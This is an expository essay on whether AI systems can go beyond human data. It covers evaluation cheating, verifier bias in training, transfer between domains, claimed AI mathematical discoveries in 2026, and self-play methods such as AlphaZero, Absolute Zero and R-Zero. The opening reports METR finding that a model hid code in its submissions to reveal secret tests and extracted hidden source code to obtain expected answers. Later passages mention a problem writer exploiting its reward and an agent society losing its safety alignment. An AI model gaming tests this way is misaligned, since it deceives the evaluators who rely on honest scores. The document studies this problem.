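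A model may also attack the test itself. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

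When METR counted attempts in which it found cheating as failures, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. The scoring program could not distinguish cheating from honest work, so METR had to look for cheating separately and may have missed some.

### How training amplifies a flaw

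A flawed test distorts the score in an evaluation, but in training it also changes the model. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly once in 1,000 attempts and fools the tests with a trick once in 100. Ten of every eleven passing attempts are then cheats, so a model that learned to imitate the passing attempts perfectly would cheat about 91 percent of the time, up from 1 percent.

On an easier task that the model solves honestly half the time, the same trick would account for only 2 percent of the passes. Flawed tests therefore do the most damage on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones a model needs in order to keep improving. A single trick may also work on thousands of tasks and be reinforced by each one, whereas honest solutions differ from task to task.

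With scores instead of passes and fails, small biases can have large effects. Developers often limit how far a model moves from its starting point $\pi$ by subtracting a penalty with strength $\beta$. Under ideal training, the new model $\pi'$ then satisfies

$$\pi'(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. Suppose a judge gives padded answers 0.2 points more than equally good plain ones, and the model starts out writing both equally often. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds of padding rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and 98 percent of the answers end up padded. If $\beta$ is 1, only 55 percent do. But the stronger penalty holds back real improvements just as much, because the formula treats 0.2 points for better reasoning exactly like 0.2 points for padding.

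Random marking errors matter less, since they tend to cancel out over many attempts. A consistent error pushes the model in the same direction each time, so the model converges towards the verifier's bias, as it did with the biased estimate of flat prices. Replacing a compromised test helps until the model finds a weakness in the new one. Somebody has to notice a weakness before replacing the test, and in the cases above that took engineers, a panel of stronger models or a close look at how the model had passed.

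### Do gains carry over to unchecked fields?

If judges are easy to exploit, developers could train models only on tasks with good checks and hope the benefits carry over to other tasks. For example, practice in mathematics might teach careful reasoning that also helps in legal argument.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this by training versions of a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the subject and the source of the reward. An answer check compared the final answer with a known one. A reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the whole response without access to the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model compares answers to open-ended requests with a standard set.

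| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Answer check | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with an answer check improved open-ended answers, but only to about half the level achieved with conversation prompts and a reward model. Part of that improvement may come from a pretrained model learning to answer requests in an orderly way. Training on conversation, however, improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning from human preferences. If so, human data was still contributing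 through the reward model.

A model also judges AlpacaEval, so some of the reward model's advantage could come from the two models favoring similar answers. However, length and formatting explain little of the advantage. On a second open-ended test that adjusts for both, the conversation-trained model won 77.0 percent of comparisons and the mathematics-trained one won 62.8 percent.

Training on more questions with an answer check didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, had trained this way on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, and it scored 30.3 percent on AlpacaEval. A model apparently needs some other source of feedback for qualities that an answer check doesn't measure, and in this experiment that source was human preference.

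## Have these systems found anything that no human had written down?

If practice with external feedback can take a model beyond its human data, it should by now have produced results that nobody had written down. Mathematics is the best place to look, because a proof checker can verify a proof that no person has seen.

A result counts as a discovery here if it was absent from the written record, someone independent has checked it, and it came from the system rather than its users. A claim can easily fail the first condition. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* explains that the model had found the answers in ten existing papers. A proof checker could not have caught this mistake, because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

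A system that meets all three conditions has produced something outside its training text, which supports the extension claim. This doesn't show that the system could have produced it without human data, since it may have needed everything people had written on the subject.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language for proofs. It wrote many versions of each problem, about 80 million statements in all. AlphaProof then practised on these statements by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because Lean can still check a proof of the altered statement.

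Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and that AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, had solved a fourth. AlphaProof found its proofs itself, but the people who set the problems already had solutions, so the result fails the first condition.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its generator, a language model that modifies the more successful programs found so far, and its evaluator, which scores the new versions. Suppose the task is to place 20 points in a square so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. The evaluator runs each program and measures the smallest distance between any two points. A program that raises this distance from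 0.21 to 0.22 becomes a starting point for further changes. The system also keeps some programs that differ from the current leaders, so that the search doesn't narrow to variations on one early success. The improvements accumulate in this collection of programs, not in the language model's weights.

Researchers have used AlphaEvolve to establish limits on how well any fast program can solve the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Under a standard assumption of computer science, each limit rules out any fast program that always finds a route within a certain percentage of the shortest. These limits were new to mathematics, so the result meets the first condition.

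It is less clear how much credit belongs to AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person gives the system instructions, a starting program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. An expert who rewrites the scoring rule after each disappointing run adds information to the search, even if the system writes every program.

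### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements are weak evidence of how often the systems fail. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by fixing the problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures he considered important and difficult. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that 652 problems were still open at the time.

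Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean that passed a checker designed to resist cheating. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

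Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to its setup. The table lists the five problems Astra solved at least once across all attempts.

| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
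| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, and 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. But luck is a poor explanation for problems 74 and 126, which no mathematician was known to have solved, because Astra solved them every time.

The benchmark probably understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on.

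These solutions meet all three conditions. No proofs were known when Epoch AI chose the problems, a program outside OpenAI checked the answers, and nobody guided the model through an attempt. They also illustrate how much a discovery can depend on human data, since Astra could draw on both its pretraining and a large research library.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

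### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They come from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so these figures can't be used to calculate a success rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

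Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Of the 719 that remained, 300 (about 42 percent) had their main results formalized in Lean, according to Signal Desk's *Mathematicians will need years to make sense of OpenAI’s latest drop* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest, and there are far more manuscripts than specialists can check quickly.

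The first readers disagreed about the quality. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

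According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), one result that amazed mathematicians concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, is the stronger claim that every zero apart from some well-understood ones has a real part of exactly 1/2.

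It is also uncertain how independently the model worked. Confirming in Lean that a proof is valid doesn't show how much help the model had. OpenAI says a single prompt to a single agent produced nearly every paper, but it hasn't released the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

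OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It released the model's work on two of them but withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies modern particle physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until outsiders can check the proof, it fails the second condition.

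### Two famous problems

In September 2026, OpenAI said an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports an immediate dispute over unpublished work by outside mathematicians. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working on the problem privately, had been developing their own solution. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

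A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code OpenAI published did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code represents a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is therefore probably correct, but its origin is disputed and it is weak evidence that a model can make such a discovery alone.

On 20 November, Alpöge then announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

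MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that separate tools compared the proved statement with the version of the hypothesis already in the library, which rules out a valid proof of a different theorem. Several checking programs accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them could not explain the result. The records also show that the main results use only Lean's standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. The proof also confirms OpenAI's claim about 7/8, since zeros at 1/2 can't lie above 7/8, but it doesn't show that the model's argument for that claim was valid.

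Alpöge and Claude share the credit. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge took his approach from Sergei Stepanov, who proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting in 1969. Stepanov's argument depends on a calculus tool that doesn't work for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many steps the series needed. He credits Claude with the crucial parts of the argument, in which he says he is not yet an expert. The proof therefore clearly meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third, because a mathematician chose the approach.

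On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. If the draft can be repaired, people may have been close to a proof without AI.

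### The enzyme dispute

Computers can find patterns in genetic data, but only experiments can show what those patterns do. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and suggested it might lead to a new way to edit genes.

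Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of the enzyme. About 950 agents, or copies of Claude that could plan and carry out tasks, worked for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these to the 20 most promising. One agent then found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

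Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. He told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that they had linked the enzyme to the repeating pattern more than a year before. They hadn't published this, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

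Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, it also acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. The claimed discovery is the pattern beside the enzyme. There is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

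If both accounts are accurate, Claude independently found the pattern, which people in Copenhagen had already found but not published. Their earlier work would help confirm that the pattern is real. If Mestre's drafts did reach the training data, however, Claude may have recognized something it had read. An outside audit of that data would be better evidence than a statement from either side. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, considers the results interesting but preliminary.

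Researchers can also test this deliberately with unpublished work. In July 2026, Kirgis and co-authors gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents were evidently much better at running experiments than at producing findings that experts accept.

### New concepts or new combinations

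Most of these results answer questions people had already asked, using terms people had already defined. For instance, a counterexample to one of Erdős's conjectures can be very surprising without introducing a new idea.

In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In Alpöge's account, a known method works after he replaces one of its parts, which sounds more like a new combination. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built.

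The same is true of most proofs by people, though. Mathematicians define new concepts in terms of old ones, so a proof that uses only known ingredients can still contain a new concept. A better sign is whether others can use an idea from the proof to solve different problems. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard points out in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human fully understands the argument, and this will be hard to judge until someone does.

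A theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, has simplified his work. But he doubts that anyone understands the proof, which has not yet passed checking. He can build on the theorem if it is true, but he can't yet reuse the ideas behind it.

People have also found results in the model's proofs that it had not been asked for. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, examined an OpenAI proof about the limits of Boolean circuits, a simple model of computation. In December 2026, they found that it settled a harder problem than the one OpenAI had set the model.

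The model may have come up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts itself. Several mathematicians thought certain ones were too specific, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have posed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was setting some of its own tasks, which a strong version of the replacement claim requires.

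### Have later models learned from these discoveries?

AlphaProof learned from its own proofs during training, and AlphaEvolve builds each program on earlier ones. For the discoveries of 2026, the clearest example so far of new work building on earlier results involves people. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture has already inspired further work in both fields.

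There is less evidence that the discoveries have improved later models. As of 29 October, none of the models Epoch AI had tested on the 68 Erdős conjectures had a published training cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 were still unsolved. Epoch AI expects the solutions to enter the training data of future models. It treats this as a problem for its benchmark, because a model could then recall a proof instead of finding one. But training on the solutions could also let one model's discovery help the next.

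A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the new proofs and one without, and compare them on problems that are still open. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A developer who tried it with the October manuscripts would have to decide what to do with the 58 percent that had no Lean proof of their main result.

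## How far have systems got when human data was withheld?

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came from models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't show how much of that writing was necessary. Researchers can test this more directly by withholding one kind of human data and measuring what a system still learns.

### No human games

DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned Go from databases of human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network started from random weights and learned without any human games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

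For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate, $v$, of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs a tree search of 800 simulated continuations. The search favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. If the network gives a move a probability of 5 percent, but 480 of the 800 simulations choose it, the search has raised its share to 60 percent.

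Training then makes the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf p$, more like the search's shares, $\boldsymbol\pi$, and its estimate $v$ more like the actual result, $z$. It does this by reducing

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where the last term discourages large weights. The next search starts from a better network and so tends to find better moves. At each stage, the network has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and that player comes from computation alone.

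How much information a game's result provides also depends on the opponent. If a player wins with probability $p$ and there are no draws, the result provides $-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits, which is one bit when $p$ is 50 percent but only 0.08 bits when it is 99 percent. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong and improves at the same rate, so the result stays uncertain however good both become. In the 2022 discussion of bootstrapping, harsimony expected a model of fixed size to level off. Gwern agreed, except for a model large enough to solve the game completely.

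Self-play in Go can start from random moves because AlphaZero can only choose legal moves and every game ends with a score. The first games are terrible, but one side still wins, and the network learns a little from each result.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated games for a total of about 20,000 chip-hours. The full nine-hour run produced 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The trained program won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It had also discovered for itself the 12 openings most popular with human players.

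People still built a good deal of knowledge into AlphaZero. It had a perfect copy of the rules, which it used to simulate moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The network's inputs and outputs matched the grid of the board. The researchers also counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws, and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. But AlphaZero had to learn for itself which moves were good. Its success is strong evidence that a system can do without human examples when it has exact rules and can simulate their consequences quickly.

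### No human problems or answers

A language model can't learn to write programs by playing Go, but it can set itself problems. Gwern suggested in the same 2022 discussion that a code-writing model might do this by learning to imitate a program interpreter. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a real interpreter instead.

The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, if the program finds medians and the input is the list 3, 1, 2, the output is 2. The model then practises predicting the output, or finding an input that produces a given output (here, any list with a median of 2). In a third exercise, it sees several inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Python checks every answer, so nobody has to write an answer key.

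The same model also earns a reward for the problems it proposes. If it solves a problem in a fraction $\bar r$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing that problem is $1-\bar r$, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875. This favours difficult problems that the model can sometimes solve.

Zhao and colleagues gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say it could have managed without it. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 problems selected by people, scored 48.6, but it had started from a general version of the same model family, Qwen2.5. When Zhao and colleagues also started from the general version, their model scored only 46.8. Problems the model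 set itself were therefore competitive with human ones, but not clearly better.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter as well. They made two copies of a pretrained model. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems. The other, the Solver, answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

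where $\hat p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, minus a penalty for writing similar problems. The reward is highest when half the answers agree, which serves the same purpose as an equally strong opponent in Go. The Solver then trains on problems for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 42.6 percent on seven mathematics tests. In the version on the right, a single model did both jobs. Google's Gemini judged whether the majority answers were correct.

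| Round | Two models: test score | Two models: correct majority answers | One model: test score | One model: correct majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. As the problems got harder, the majority answers became less reliable, and the two-model version began to decline after the third round. Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. The model peaked when fewer than half the majority answers were right, while a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked when 71 percent were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, also contributed.

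They think the single-model version did worse because a model is overconfident about problems it wrote. Zhao and colleagues used one model for both jobs without this difficulty, probably because they used Python to check the answers.

Huang and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with human-written answers. It averaged 50.6 percent, against 49.9 percent for R-Zero in the same comparison. Training with R-Zero first and then on these problems scored 2.35 points higher than training on the problems alone, so the two kinds of training are at least partly complementary.

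### What the pretrained model contributed

These methods are often called "zero data", but this means only that people add no problems or answers after pretraining. Both experiments suggest that much of the improvement depends on pretraining, which exposes the model to many problems and leaves it already able to write useful ones. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the model for problems without training it to propose better ones, its average score fell by only 1.4 points. In R-Zero, problems from an untrained Challenger produced about a third of the gain in mathematics for the 4-billion-parameter model and two thirds for an 8-billion-parameter one.

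Stronger starting models also gained more. Absolute Zero raised the average scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The smallest appeared to level off on the kinds of problem it had practised. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which started out weaker, gained only 3.2 points.

The instructions also rely on pretraining, because a model with random weights could not follow them. Huang and colleagues tell the Challenger to act as an expert who writes competition problems and to aim for problems that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve.

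Later researchers have extended the approach to other tasks. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information without human-written practice questions, and reports that they match or exceed strong models trained with such questions. *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models to reason about pictures, using a third role that writes code to draw the pictures. *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to long documents, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the Challenger and Solver.

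These loops still stall, partly because they can seem to produce new problems while repeating old ones (*R-Diverse*, 2026). R-Zero compares problems only within a batch, so the Challenger can return to an earlier type in a later round. R-Zero also compares wording, so a problem about two trains and one about two water pumps may look different even if the calculation is the same.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested self-play on programming in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They conclude that a self-play loop stalls when it produces more data but no more information that the next version of the model can learn. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) adds that further training then behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own output. It also cites research that attributes the stall to the problem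 writer exploiting flaws in its reward.

Several proposed remedies reintroduce outside input. Liu and colleagues recommend larger models and new sources of tasks and context. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's loop to guide the Challenger. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a systematic study which found that self-play collapses unless something controls what enters the training set and ties the reward to reality. Models can clearly set themselves useful practice, but there is little evidence yet that they can keep doing so for many rounds without outside help.

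### No human text at all

AlphaZero started with random weights, but nobody knows how to train a useful English-language model that way without human text. Suppose the correct response to a question is one particular answer of 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random model would write it about once in

$$50{,}000^{20}\approx10^{94}$$

attempts. A computer that had made a trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made only about $4\times10^{29}$. Accepting $10^{20}$ different wordings would still leave one success in about $10^{74}$ attempts.

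Partial rewards could greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a verifier reported how many tokens at the start of an answer were correct, the model could find the first token after about 50,000 attempts on average, keep it, and move on to the second. Finding all 20 would take about a million attempts. But such a verifier must already have the answer, and its reports would give the model about 312 bits of information, enough to specify every token. If people had written the answer, this would be an indirect way of training on human text.

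More realistic partial rewards contain less information. A program might get some credit for running without an error and more for each test it passes. This helps a model that can almost write a working program, but random tokens from a large vocabulary rarely form a program that does anything useful.

Another possibility is to train the model on tasks of increasing difficulty. The first tasks might need only one correct token, which a random model finds once in 50,000 attempts. The next might need two, the first of which the model has already learned. If each stage added only one new token, no stage would take more than about 50,000 attempts on average. This assumes that each skill carries over to the next task, but Qu's experiment with string operations casts doubt on that.

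A random start is much easier in a small formal language. A language with ten instructions has only a million possible six-instruction programs, and a computer can run them all. The language's grammar can also exclude invalid programs, much as the rules of chess exclude illegal moves. Minimo (2024), which Zhao and colleagues mention, is a small-scale example of learning from scratch with something like a language. It trains a system to pose conjectures and prove them in formal mathematics, starting with a set of axioms and an untrained network that can write only well-formed conjectures.

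English is also difficult to learn this way because its meanings are conventions. A model can learn what a program does by running it, but the result doesn't show that English speakers call this finding the "median". The model would also have to learn to read the question, whereas AlphaZero received each position in a form that already matched the board. A group of models might invent its own language and use it to solve problems. That would support the from-scratch claim, but people and models would need some contact to understand each other.

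### No later knowledge

A researcher could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, then test whether it can make later discoveries. Suppose the cut-off is 1910. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference in 1915. The model could check its own theory against measurements in the old texts. If it arrived at a theory equivalent to Einstein's, this would be strong evidence that it could go well beyond its data.

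Keeping all later knowledge from a model trained on old texts would be difficult. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and a question that mentions curved space gives away much of the answer. If developers used a current model to teach the old one how to answer questions, the current model could also pass on later ideas.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Current models train on far more text than exists from before 1910, so the model might fail because it was weak in general. Success would support the extension claim but not the from-scratch claim, since the model would still have centuries of human physics to build on.

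Every language model has a cut-off, and problems that were still open at that point test whether the model can go beyond what people knew then. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős's conjectures are the clearest example so far, although its cut-off was only months before it solved them. A much older cut-off would make a better test in one respect, because historians know which discoveries came next and what evidence people used to make them. *LittleLearner* was a related test that withheld knowledge by school level instead of date.

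### No people in the group

Human knowledge grows partly because people pass ideas on, so a population of models might achieve more than one model alone. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) built software to study how texts change as models pass them to each other.

In one test, a model wrote a story, another model rewrote it, and so on for 50 generations. The stories changed in bursts, with periods of copying in between. From about the 14th to the 41st generation, they were variations on similar material. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" disappeared after a few generations.

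Perez and colleagues also ran groups of ten models for ten generations. Each model received stories from its neighbours and used them to write a new one. With each generation, the stories became more like one another and less like the original ones. This happened fastest when every model received stories from all the others, and slowest when the models were arranged in a circle and received stories only from their immediate neighbours. Models instructed to make their stories as different as possible didn't converge in the same way, though their stories still moved further from the first generation.

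These results are preliminary, with five runs of each group, and they concern similarity of wording, not knowledge. The models generated variants and passed them on, but nothing in the experiment selected better stories over worse ones, so there was no reason to expect improvement. The models were also pretrained, so human stories influenced everything they wrote even though no person took part.

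Other studies have found drift in isolated groups. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes research in which long conversations between language models settled into similar states whatever the original topic. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites an experiment in which an isolated society of AI agents gradually lost its safety alignment, the safe behaviour its developers had trained into it.

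AlphaEvolve's collection of programs improves because an evaluator checks them. To find out whether a population of models adds anything beyond such a check, researchers could compare two groups given the same number of attempts, one with a shared record of checked solutions and one without any sharing. If the group with the record solved more problems, and kept its lead on new ones, it would have accumulated useful knowledge.

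### Schaul's conditions for a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind imagines an agent learning in a closed system, which receives no outside input. An outside observer measures the agent's performance but can't tell it the results. Schaul argues that the agent can master any desired ability if three conditions hold.

The first is feedback that is informative and aligned with what the observer wants. Since the observer can't intervene, the system needs a substitute, such as a reward function or a critic, that stays reliable as the agent changes. R-Zero's majority vote became less reliable as the problems got harder, whereas the rules of the game in AlphaZero always gave the correct result.

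The second condition is coverage, meaning the agent's experience must include everything the observer cares about. Perfect feedback doesn't guarantee this. Even if a verifier could recognise the correct 20-token answer every time, a random model would learn nothing from it, because the model would never write that answer. Coverage is also poor when a Challenger keeps posing the same kind of problem, even if every answer is right.

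The third is enough capacity and resources. Schaul mostly sets this aside by assuming that computing power will keep growing, but it can be decisive for an existing system, as the smallest Absolute Zero model suggests.

Schaul's example is a closed system for mathematics. An agent writes proofs, a program such as Lean checks them, and the agent earns a reward for each new theorem. It can also state lemmas and reuse them. The observer waits to see whether the agent proves the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude's proof did not come from such a system. Schaul acknowledges that mathematics avoids most of the feedback problem, since proof checkers already exist.

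He thinks no current method of training language models has feedback good enough for a closed system. Next-token prediction relies on real text, but it is only loosely related to what people want and can't take the model beyond that text. Human ratings reflect what people want, but a system that collects them is no longer closed. A reward model trained on past ratings can be part of a closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit it, and it becomes less reliable as the agent's answers change.

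He proposes solving this with many "language games", a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Each game has rules for an exchange in language and a way to score the players at the end. A negotiation, for example, could score each side by the value of what it obtains. A good score is easier to write for one narrow game than for intelligence in general, and a large enough variety of games could provide the coverage. The agent might eventually invent new games.

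The argument helps diagnose why a loop stalls, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet the conditions. "Any desired ability" also includes abilities a closed system couldn't develop, such as knowing the genders of unseen French nouns, unless somebody had supplied that information at the start. The claim is more plausible for abilities that computation can produce, such as playing Go or proving theorems.

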